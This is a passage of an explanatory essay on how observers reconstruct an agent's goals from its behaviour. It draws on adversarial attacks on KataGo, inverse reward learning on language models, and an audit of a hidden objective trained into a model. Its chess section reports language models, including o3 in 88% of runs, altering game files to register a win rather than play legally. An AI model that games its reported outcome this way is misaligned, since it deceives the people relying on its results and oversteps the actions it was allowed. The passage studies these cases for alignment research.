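The opponent took one corner and left hopeless stones scattered elsewhere. When KataGo passed, the opponent passed too and won on points. The match rules removed hopeless stones only where the surrounding group was provably safe, and KataGo passed before making its groups that secure. The strategy worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

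KataGo lost these games by the standard of its training reward, although it had won them by human custom. Wang and colleagues reject some people's suggestion that it passed because it was playing in a human way. Its optional features for playing under human customs were off. It had trained on many sets of rules, all with automatic scoring, and its network receives the current rules as an input. The match rules were at least as common in training as any others.

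But the losses show that KataGo's network doesn't fully follow the scoring rule when it passes, not that it is bad at Go as people play it. An observer who had learned the rules from human games would record wins for KataGo and notice nothing wrong. If she instead used the match software's results, she would see a superhuman player losing needlessly and might wonder whether it was trying to win at all. KataGo's passing is a better explanation, because when the researchers changed its code to stop it from passing until its territory was secure, it won all 1,000 games against this opponent and stayed about as strong in ordinary play.

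Wang and colleagues then trained a second opponent that beat KataGo without relying on a passing trick. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo would have lost these games under human scoring too, because its stones had been captured. The opponent won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

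These losses would badly mislead an observer who modelled KataGo as a noisily rational player. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and β is 5, such a player would choose a move that turns a certain win into a certain loss about once for every 22,000 winning moves (a ratio of e⁻¹⁰). After seeing such a blunder in game after game, the observer would conclude that KataGo was not trying to win.

For most of each game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and its estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. The simplest explanation is that KataGo was trying to win but misjudged one kind of position. The observer wrongly assumed that a strong player is equally strong in every position.

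KataGo's developers later started 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. Wang and colleagues' opponent then won none of 50 games against a newer version that examined 32 positions per move. After further training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move. These results date from 2023 and may not describe current versions of KataGo.

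### Winning at chess by changing the game

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, told language models to "win against a powerful chess engine" and let them enter moves through a command line. Some models altered the game's files instead of trying to win legally. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to play unfairly in 36% of 123 runs. Its later model o3 did so in 88% of runs and never won a normal game. Two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, never tried to play unfairly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only when the prompt strongly suggested that normal play would fail.

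An observer who recorded only the board would see some ordinary moves and then a position that no legal move could have produced. She might conclude that she had missed a rule of chess. If she had recorded every command, she would have evidence that the agent was playing a larger game than chess.

| | Chess | The larger game |
|---|---|---|
| State | The position on the board | The files the agent can reach |
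| Moves | Legal chess moves | Any command the computer accepts |
| Win condition | Checkmate, or the opponent resigns | The software reports a win |

Changing a file is just another move in the larger game. Lewis considered an account of baseball on which the score is whatever the scoreboard shows. On a similar account of chess, the agent has won, but on the usual account it stopped playing chess when it changed the file.

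It is also unclear whether the agent cared about the software's report. It may have been trying to do what the user asked and believed that the request allowed changing the files. In one run, the model reasoned that nothing explicitly prohibited it. An observer could test this by adding a clear prohibition. An agent trying to follow the request should then stop, while one that wanted a recorded win by any means might continue. The prompt's wording did have some effect, since o3 was less likely to cheat when the prompt no longer called the engine powerful, but it still sometimes did.

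The experiment did not train the models, so there is no training reward to compare with their behaviour. It also used only one environment and, as Bondarenko and colleagues acknowledge, a needlessly complicated prompt. o1-preview's behaviour changed between December 2024 and later runs, possibly because the model was updated. An observer who queries a model on a company's servers therefore can't be sure its policy will stay the same.

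### Recovering rewards from language models

Developers often train chatbots with a numerical reward, and several groups have tried to recover this reward from a model's output. They train a small language model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then have the original and trained versions continue the same prompts, and look for a reward that ranks the trained version's text higher.

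*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats this ranking as a noisily rational player's choice between two options. The reward is a weighted sum of features that a fixed language model computes from the text, and the learner has to find the weights. The paper assumes that the new version's text usually scores higher on the true reward, so the learner doesn't have to work out whether training rewarded or penalized toxic text.

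Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a simpler method based on finding a large margin between the two kinds of text. The recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for a model with 70 million parameters and 89% for one with 410 million. The researchers then retrained the original models on the recovered reward. The table gives the probability of toxic output on one set of prompts.

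| Model | Before training | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The recovered reward reproduced the effect of training in both models, but the result for the larger one is weak evidence because the true reward had reduced its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points. Training on a reward recovered from a badly trained version of the smaller model raised toxicity to 16.51%.

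Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of learning. Eight of the rewards for the smaller model performed similarly well, although some mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. The variety is a problem for an observer, because choosing a reward that suits a task doesn't show which reward the model was trained on.

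Bou and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by keeping a probability distribution over the weights and narrowing it in five rounds, each with new data. When they trained a model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, the model's text stayed fluent and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The method worked less well for helpfulness, where the recovered reward agreed with only about 73% of the preferences.

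A narrow distribution shows only that the weights are fairly certain, given these features. The true reward came from a separate neural network, and a weighted sum of those features may be unable to match it no matter how certain the weights are.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or barely separated. Models trained on the resulting reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward.

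Patel and colleagues' results also show that predicting preferences and recovering the reward are different tasks. They measured each recovered reward's distance from the true one after removing differences in scale and starting point. The version that best separated toxic from harmless text had a distance of 0.82, compared with 0.69 and 0.71 for the two standard methods. In the text, they describe this version as the closest to the true reward, but their table shows that it was further away than both standard methods.

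Retraining can rule out a reward that produces gibberish, but it can't establish that a reward is the right one. In the original CoinRun levels, a reward for reaching the right-hand end would train much the same behaviour as a reward for getting the coin, so both would pass the retraining test unless someone moved the coin.

### Objectives in ordinary words

A list of weights doesn't tell most people what a model is after. *Obj-Disco*, a method that Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, developed, describes a reward as a short list of objectives in English, each with a weight. It requires the reward scores and copies of the model saved at several points during training. It builds the list one objective at a time:

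1. It finds prompts for which the current list explains the reward scores badly.
2. It shows a language model how the answers to these prompts changed during training, and asks it to describe the trend.
3. It keeps the suggestion that most improves the prediction of the scores.
4. It checks that other language models can apply the description consistently, and that the objective changes in a regular way during training.

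To test a list of objectives, Chen and colleagues train a new model on it, then divide its average true reward by that of a model trained on the true reward. *Obj-Disco* consistently scored above 90%, both for rewards that the researchers built from three known objectives and for publicly available reward models.

This percentage is difficult to interpret because it includes the reward the model already earned before training. Suppose a model earns 8 points before training and 10 after training on the true reward. For a model that earns 9 after training on the recovered objectives, the percentage would be 90%, although it made only half the improvement. Adding 100 points to each total would raise the percentage to over 99% without changing either model's behaviour.

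In a more direct comparison, people saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four other answers. They chose the *Obj-Disco* model's answer 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best alternative method and 20.6% for the untrained model, where guessing would give 25%. Retraining therefore reproduced the reward much better than it reproduced recognizable behaviour.

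Chen and colleagues also examined a reward model meant to encourage helpful answers. One list of objectives from *Obj-Disco* included giving more specific advice and longer answers, but also discussing illegal or unethical acts more permissively. A language model that judged the lists concluded that the method had found an undesirable objective in 20 of 34 trials. A version that could choose only from three prewritten objectives did so in 8 trials, and a version with fifteen did so in 15. With so few trials, the method's advantage over the fifteen-objective version could be due to chance.

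*Obj-Disco* receives the reward scores, so it explains the training reward rather than discovering it from behaviour. Researchers can make the problem harder by hiding an objective. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a language model, then asked separate teams to find it using prompts and tools for examining the network. Because the researchers chose the objective, they can tell whether a team is right. But the audit only tests whether teams can find one planted objective, and a developer may need to find several that nobody intended.

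### Why the reconstructions went wrong

The CoinRun observer infers the wrong goal because her records contain no level in which the coin and the right-hand end are in different places, so better reasoning about those records would not help. Rare rules that never come up in recorded games cause the same kind of error.

The observer is wrong about the boat because she assumes the boat's goal is to finish the race, and wrong about KataGo's lost rings of stones because she assumes a superhuman player never makes simple mistakes. Seeing more of the same play could make her more confident in the wrong answer. Evidence of the agent's predictions, such as KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning, is more useful.

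**A language that is too narrow** prevents the observer from stating the right objective. This can happen when she considers only weighted sums of certain features, or only objectives from a list written in advance. In Go, it would happen if she had words for winning and losing but not for the margin. Persistent errors in her predictions are a warning sign, and *Obj-Disco* uses them to decide where to look for a new objective.

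With a **misdrawn boundary**, the observer studies a different game from the one the agent is playing. She left out the commands that could change the board when studying the language models, and when interpreting KataGo's passes she included a discussion of dead stones that was not part of its game.

Even without any of the four errors, the ambiguity from reward shaping would remain. A case can have more than one cause, so the table gives the main one for each.

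| Case | Rulebook payoff | Training reward | What an observer might reconstruct | What later evidence showed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Getting the coin | The same | Get the coin | The agent ran past the coin and through the end wall | Unseen situations |
| CoastRunners | Finishing the race, as most people understand it | Points for hitting targets | Finish the race, but badly | Circling earned more points than human players got | Wrong assumption about the player |
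| KataGo, passing early | More points once the players have removed dead stones | The result under automatic scoring | Win by the human count | It lost under rules it had trained on | Misdrawn boundary |
| KataGo, losing a ring of stones | Winning | Mainly winning | Something other than winning | It was over 99% sure of winning until shortly before the capture | Wrong assumption about the player |
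| Language models against a chess engine | Winning by legal moves | None in this experiment | Win at chess | Some models altered the game's files | Misdrawn boundary |
| Models trained to avoid toxic text | No official rules; the aim was harmless text | A toxicity classifier's score | A weighted sum of text features | Retraining often reduced toxicity, but different rewards worked about equally well | Too narrow a language |
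| Model trained to be helpful | No official rules; the aim was helpful answers | A reward model's score | Clearer and more detailed answers | Training also encouraged permissiveness about illegal acts | Too narrow a language |
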